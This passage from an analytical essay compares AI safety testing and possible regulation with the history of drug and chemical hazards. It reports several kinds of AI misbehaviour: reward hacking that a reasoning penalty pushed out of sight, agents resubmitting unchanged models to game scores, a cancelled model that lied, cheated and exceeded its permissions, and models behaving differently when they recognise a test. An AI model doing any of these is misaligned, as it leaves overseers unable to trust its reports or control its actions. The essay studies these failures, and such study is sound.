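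It also helps to measure the harm, or people's exposure to it, after the change. Blood tests showed that removing lead from petrol worked, whereas a label that rounds trans fat down to zero reveals little about how much a customer has eaten. But measuring the old harm cannot reveal a new one. Some American refiners replaced lead with MTBE, a compound that later contaminated drinking water.

### A penalty on written reasoning

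Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to earn a high score without doing the task, known as reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally also applied to this reasoning.

Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

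If the number of shortcuts rose as much as the signs of them did, then for every 1,000 at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

The problem had grown by a quarter, but a developer who counted only the words would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. Wentworth's software executive made the same mistake by counting error messages.

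Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. There the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first run. The comparison does not show why shortcuts became more common, and that increase could have happened without the penalty. Google analysed one small run that was not part of any product, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

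The result also doesn't show that the model was trying to hide anything. If mentioning a shortcut made a penalty more likely, training would have favoured shortcuts the model didn't mention, just as it favoured clips in which the robot hand seemed to hold the ball. The episode doesn't show that penalties always conceal faults either, because this penalty fell partly on the evidence of the fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

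### Repairs that work mainly on the test

Training on the behaviour itself can also give misleading results. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes an attempt to correct models that did harm while working as agents. Its researchers trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in the test. The model then did better on the test, but not on audits whose results the researchers had not used in training. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

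Another method did improve the model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The researchers trained the model on documents about Claude's constitution, a statement of how Anthropic wants it to behave, and on stories about AI systems that act admirably. This material looked nothing like the test, so an improvement on the test was more likely to reflect a general change in behaviour.

A repair can also remove a fault in most situations and leave it in a few. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three ways to prevent or undo this: mixing good examples with the bad ones, training on good examples afterwards, and telling the model during training that the user wants the bad behaviour. The last method is meant to stop the model from learning to behave that way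 when nobody asks.

All three often eliminated bad behaviour on standard tests, but it came back when a question resembled the original bad examples. Even then, the repaired models misbehaved less often than unrepaired ones. Ngo can cite this reduction as evidence for his view, while Wentworth can cite the fact that standard tests no longer detect the remaining fault. The experiments were small and artificial, but a rare trigger could matter a great deal in a widely used product. If one conversation in a thousand contained a trigger and the model misbehaved in a tenth of those, 100 million conversations would include 10,000 bad ones.

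Training on good examples can even make a model behave worse. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports experiments with four models and three subject areas, in which training on well-behaved examples increased misbehaviour on a related test every time. One small model misbehaved on 31.2% of a related set of privacy questions after training on good examples about privacy, compared with 13% after training on examples about safety instead. A developer who retested only the original cases could therefore miss a new fault in closely related ones.

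### Ten faults that AI agents reduced

The best evidence that training can remove faults comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten faults that researchers already knew how to measure, including sycophancy, deception and claims that a source does not support. For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a repair. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a small open model for about half an hour and receive a score.

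The agents had to improve the model on three to five different tests of the same fault. Their score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any of them is zero. For example, a method that closed 60% of the gap to a perfect result on each of two tests but achieved nothing on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

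For all ten faults, the agents' highest-scoring method also worked on a held-out test they hadn't been told about. The methods the researchers selected for further testing reduced nearly all the faults in longer simulated conversations and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents tuned a model to only one test, the improvement did not carry over. It is much harder to do well on several different tests without a real change in behaviour.

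Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored methods.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had to address all ten faults together because repairing one can worsen another. After about 60 hours, the model it was working on scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was tuning the model to simulated conversations like those used as an independent check in the main experiment, so the score is weaker evidence that the faults were gone.

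Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their results support Ngo's view for faults that people can measure in several ways, but do not show what happens to faults that nobody measures.

### How a held-out test loses its value

A test becomes less useful as a warning once people use it to choose between versions. Suppose a model gives flattering answers to 10% of questions, and its developer tries 50 different repairs, each in its own version, none of which works. The developer then tests every version on 200 questions. Some will score better than others by chance, and the best of the 50 will typically flatter on only about 5.5% of the questions. On new questions, that version will flatter about 10% of the time.

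The developer therefore writes a held-out test and decides to release a version only if it flatters on at most 7% of the questions. A version that is no better than the original has about a 9% chance of passing by luck. Whenever a version fails, the developer tries another on the same test.

| Questions in the held-out test | Chance that one useless version passes | Chance that at least one of ten passes |
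|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9% | over 60% |
| 800 | 0.2% | 2% |

Information leaks from the held-out questions even though the model was never trained on them and the people making the repairs never saw them, because each failure leads the developer to discard one version and try another. After ten attempts, a pass on this smaller test is weak evidence that the fault is gone.

The larger test holds up better, but if an expert needs 15 minutes to write each question and mark the answer, 800 questions take 200 hours. When the test reveals a fault, the obvious next step is to study the bad answers and train against them. A developer who does this needs a new test to find out whether the repair worked.

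Chen and colleagues used their held-out test to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so it could no longer provide an independent check on the one they picked. To check that method, they used the simulated conversations, which had played no part in the choice. They also caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

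Testing a model on new questions corrects for luck, but it doesn't reveal harms that the raters all miss. If another laboratory had repeated Midgley's tests on fresh samples of CFCs in 1930, the gas would have passed again. A held-out test is useful only if it uses a different method to check for harm, as Anthropic's audits did.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such a result is strong evidence that the fault was removed rather than hidden if the companies had not tuned their models to similar tasks, and weaker evidence if they had.

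### Faults that have no test

Without a test for a fault, the agents in Chen and colleagues' study would have no score to improve. Someone has to decide which dangers to investigate and how, and AI models have been much less successful at judging such research.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score AI-written proposals for safety research. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

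Even 60% may overstate the models' ability. A model that guessed would match the researchers on at least 55 of the 92 pairs about 4% of the time, and the best of ten guessing models would do so about a third of the time. But Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions, and Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap.

The task is hard for people too. Before the discussions, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the scores measure agreement with researchers, not whether the research would have found anything. A model whose judgments matched theirs perfectly would miss any danger they all missed.

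## Whether drug-style approval and monitoring would work for AI

Historians who blame institutions for product disasters usually want a regulator that can demand evidence and keep a product off the market. Medicines have had such regulators for decades, and several writers have proposed something similar for AI. Congress and the FDA built American drug regulation in steps, mostly after disasters, and some of those steps would suit AI models better than others.

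### What each step added to drug control

When Massengill sold its elixir in 1937, American law did not require safety studies of new drugs. From 1938 a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But the agency had only 60 days to object and could not check whether drugs worked, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models.

Congress closed both gaps in 1962, after thalidomide. Companies now needed explicit approval from the FDA, which had 180 days to decide, and they had to show in controlled trials that a drug did what they claimed. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* adds that patients had to give informed consent to experimental treatments. Many Americans who took Merrell's samples of thalidomide had not known the drug was experimental.

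Merrell had also hardly supervised the doctors who handed out those samples. In 1963 the FDA divided trials into stages. After animal tests, a company now typically gives a drug to 20–80 people to find a safe dose, then to as many as a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Finally it tests the drug on several hundred to several thousand patients, usually against a placebo or another treatment. A severe, common harm should therefore appear while few people are taking the drug.

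Thalidomide also changed animal testing. In 1966 the FDA laid the foundation for three standard sets of studies, covering fertility, malformations, and development around and after birth. The Society of Toxicology notes that companies must now test for harm to embryos in at least two species, even if no one suspects a problem.

The last step was to collect reports of side effects after release. Doctors' early warnings about thalidomide had gone mainly to the companies selling it. The 1962 law made American manufacturers pass such reports to the FDA, and in 1964 Britain began giving doctors yellow cards for reporting side effects to an official committee.

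Regulators can find a problem in these reports without knowing what to look for. They check whether any illness makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Suppose liver failure appears in 40 of 1,000 reports about a new drug and in 500 of 100,000 reports about all other drugs. The ratio of the two shares is

(40 / 1,000) / (500 / 100,000) = 8

Analysts commonly treat a ratio above 2 as worth investigating. But doctors rarely report an illness unless they suspect the drug caused it, so analysts might never notice a drug that slightly raised the number of heart attacks.

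### Which steps can find an unknown hazard

| Step | Gap it closed | Can it find an unknown hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of safety before sale, 1938 | Companies could sell untested drugs | Yes, if the harm is quick and visible |
| Proof of effect, 1962 | Companies could sell useless drugs | Sometimes, because the comparison group makes unexpected differences visible |
| Informed consent, 1962 | Patients could be in an experiment without knowing | No |
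| Trials in stages, 1963 | Thousands could receive a barely tested drug | Yes, if the harm is common and quick |
| Standard reproductive tests, 1966 | Nobody had to test drugs on pregnant animals | Only harm to reproduction, whatever its cause |
| Reports after release, 1960s | Complaints often reached only the manufacturer | Yes, if the illness is unusual enough for someone to suspect the drug |

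A study of pregnant animals can reveal that a drug deforms embryos even if nobody has thought of how it might do so, but it would not reveal slow damage to the mother's heart. CFCs would have passed all six steps because they did not harm the people who used them. Trans fats would probably have passed too, because a trial of a few thousand people is far too small to show the extra heart attacks.

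Most safety tests of AI models resemble toxicology before 1966 because testers write questions to reveal faults they already suspect, such as sycophancy or a willingness to help make weapons. A few checks are more open-ended, such as the expert testing that raised doubts about GPT-4o, but OpenAI had no rule requiring it to take those doubts into account.

### Proposals to copy drug approval

Officials usually act against an AI product only after it has done harm, often too late to repair the damage. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* contrasts this with drug approval, where the manufacturer must prove its case before selling the drug. The institute, which is critical of the big technology companies, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that companies have most reason to cooperate before approval, because they cannot sell anything until the regulator agrees. The FDA's powers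 and record are weaker once a drug is on sale. In 1925 the Surgeon General had no power to withhold approval from leaded petrol, so its makers never had to find out how it affected the public.

*Certified Safe* sets out a detailed scheme for AI, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft types. A developer planning to use more than a certain amount of computing power would need permission to start training. During training, the regulator would list the conditions for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after meeting every condition, and would still have safety duties afterwards.

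The proposal points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. But that figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because both planes belonged to foreign airlines. Those crashes show that a regulator that relies on the manufacturer's account can approve a dangerous product. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved.

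*Certified Safe* lists five obstacles to its own scheme. Developers might use an unapproved model internally. Someone would have to write a complete list of conditions for safe release and devise a reliable experiment to test each one. Computing power may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous, and the process could slow useful innovation. For unknown hazards, the most serious obstacle is the need for a complete list, because people can't write conditions for dangers they haven't identified.

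AI Now neither supports nor opposes a new agency, but it raises the same difficulty. It thinks drug-style review works best for specific applications of AI, where reviewers can say what the product is for and check whether it works. For a general model, it may be impossible to identify every harm in advance, and the rules that protect the financial system as a whole may be a better guide. AI Now also wants regulators to examine safety and efficacy together, because how much risk is acceptable depends on the benefit.

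Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple copy of drug approval would fit AI badly. The product is hard to define, the harms are too uncertain to put probabilities on, the risks can spread beyond the original user, and many separate organisations build and adapt each system. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval outright, but they expect that regulators will have to learn from lighter rules and better tests before they can use it well.

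Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who oppose licensing, call approval before sale a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation" in a passage AI Now reprints. Delaying a useful product can lead to deaths, as it does with drugs. But the harm depends on how long the review takes, so their objection is much weaker against a test that takes a week than against a trial that lasts years.

### The rules in December 2026

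At the federal level, American developers face few binding rules on the safety of their models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an order under which companies can give security agencies early access to their models, but which does not let the government block a release. In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Its deadlines appear in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026):

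| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

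Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors. Their reporting terms will also matter, as they did in the Bureau of Mines' study of leaded petrol, whose findings needed Ethyl's approval.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's AI task force also told developers in October to report incidents. According to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), it did so because a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. A drug does no harm while it sits in the laboratory, but this model acted on the outside world during testing, so a check at the point of sale would have come too late.

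Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. In 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. The incident rules have the same weakness as doctors' reports of side effects, because a model that made millions of students slightly worse at mathematics would not produce an incident to report.

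In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that American law go further, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and government control over the pace of development (Amodei, 2026). Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of 14 days and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Like a trial stage, such a wait gives people time to notice quick harms before the model has wider effects, but it would do little about slow ones.

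The proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, called them "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, for instance by keeping out their competitors. The danger is real, as the FDA shows. AI Now acknowledges that the agency's hurdles hinder competition, and that it depends on fees from companies and has to account to them for its budget. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. But a rule can help Anthropic and still make models safer, so the proposals could still work even if Sacks is right.

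Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rather let people sue for harm under product liability law. Europe's new liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Lawsuits work much better for some hazards than for others. In a civil court, a victim usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. In the earlier example of a rare limb defect, the chance that the product was the cause was over 99.99%, so a family could win. For a heart attack in someone who ate a lot of trans fat, it was 17%, so nearly every victim would lose, although trans fat did more harm in total. Amodei wants to keep liability but says it is not enough alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate" but agrees with Amodei that liability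 is not enough.

Congress has passed little AI legislation so far, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a model because of the results of its own tests. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially for work without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company confirmed it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than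 its predecessor in two tests, according to *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala). One measured whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported what it had done.

Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI had released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, even though its testers were uneasy about it. The contrast suggests that a clear test result is harder to overrule than testers' unease, though the company may also have become more cautious. People already knew how to measure both kinds of fault found in GPT-6.1 Astra, so the case provides little evidence about unknown hazards.

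OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. If it had decided to go ahead, the June order would not have let the government stop it. In November the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. That model's test results are weaker evidence if OpenAI used the same tests to choose among versions.

### How AI models differ from drugs

A doctor prescribes a drug for a particular illness at a particular dose, but people use the same AI model to write code, talk about a divorce and revise for an exam, some for a minute a week and others for hours a day. A regulator could approve a model only for certain uses, but would struggle to enforce those limits. AI Now points out that doctors and insurers can refuse to recommend or pay for a drug they doubt, while a general chatbot usually has no such intermediary.

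AI developers also change their products far more often than drug makers do. OpenAI launched three GPT-6 models in September 2026, so a 180-day review could take up much of a model's useful life. Reviewing only the first version would miss problems like GPT-4o's flattery, which arrived in an update. Small changes can be dangerous in medicine too. Massengill's elixir was a familiar drug in a new solvent, and under the later law it would have needed its own evidence of safety. An AI regulator could require a standard set of automated tests for every update and reserve long studies of people for major changes.

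With a new drug, researchers can compare patients who take it with patients who do not. Over a billion people now use AI, and those who avoid it probably differ from them in many ways. A developer can give a new version to half its users at random, but any harm that both versions cause cancels out of the comparison, just as background lead cancelled out of Kehoe's. Researchers could instead pay people to stop using AI. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks and found that their well-being improved slightly. A similar trial with AI that measured many outcomes could reveal some harms nobody had predicted. But participants would still have colleagues and teachers who used AI, and four weeks is too short to reveal a slow loss of skill.

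A drug acts on the body of the person who takes it, whereas bad advice does most of its harm through people's decisions. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who received flattering advice liked it better, so they would be unlikely to report it as a side effect. If the advice led someone not to apologize to a friend, the friend would not know that AI was involved. AI Now asks regulators to distinguish the users of a system from the people affected by its use, and in this case only the users could easily file a report.

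Finally, some AI models show signs of recognising tests and may behave differently as a result, which a pill cannot do. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations in the company's automated audits. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on the signs that it was being tested.

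Volkswagen designed its cars' software to detect the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. University researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is monitoring what a model does in real use after release, which is more important if the model can recognise tests.

### What is easier with AI

Researchers can put the same question to a model thousands of times, change one word and ask again, without hurting a patient. This makes rare faults much easier to measure. If a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

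3 / n

A trial of 3,000 patients that finds no cases of a harm rules out harms that affect more than about one in 1,000. Similarly, a test of a million conversations that finds no failures rules out a failure rate above about three in a million. At a billion conversations a day, that rate could still mean 3,000 failures daily. This limit holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the graders can recognise a failure.

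AI companies often have better records of how their products are used than drug regulators do. Mothers who had taken thalidomide often could not remember when they took it, or even that they had. An AI developer that discovers a fault can search stored conversations to see when it began and whom it affected. But privacy rules limit such searches, and when people run a model on their own computers, its developer usually has no records.

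A company can withdraw an AI model more quickly than a drug. Ballentine recounts that to recover Massengill's elixir, FDA staff checked 20,000 sales slips in one establishment alone, and a salesman in Texas gave them the information they needed only after state authorities jailed him. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and customers may resist losing one they like. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o altogether in August 2025, so many people complained that it restored the model for paying users within days.

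Withdrawing a model quickly helps only after someone has noticed the harm. Conversation records show what a model wrote, but not whether the user later failed an exam or lost a friend. With users' consent, researchers could compare people's use of AI with their later exam results or health, much as the nurses' study compared diets with heart attacks. None of the accord's five deadlines requires such a study.
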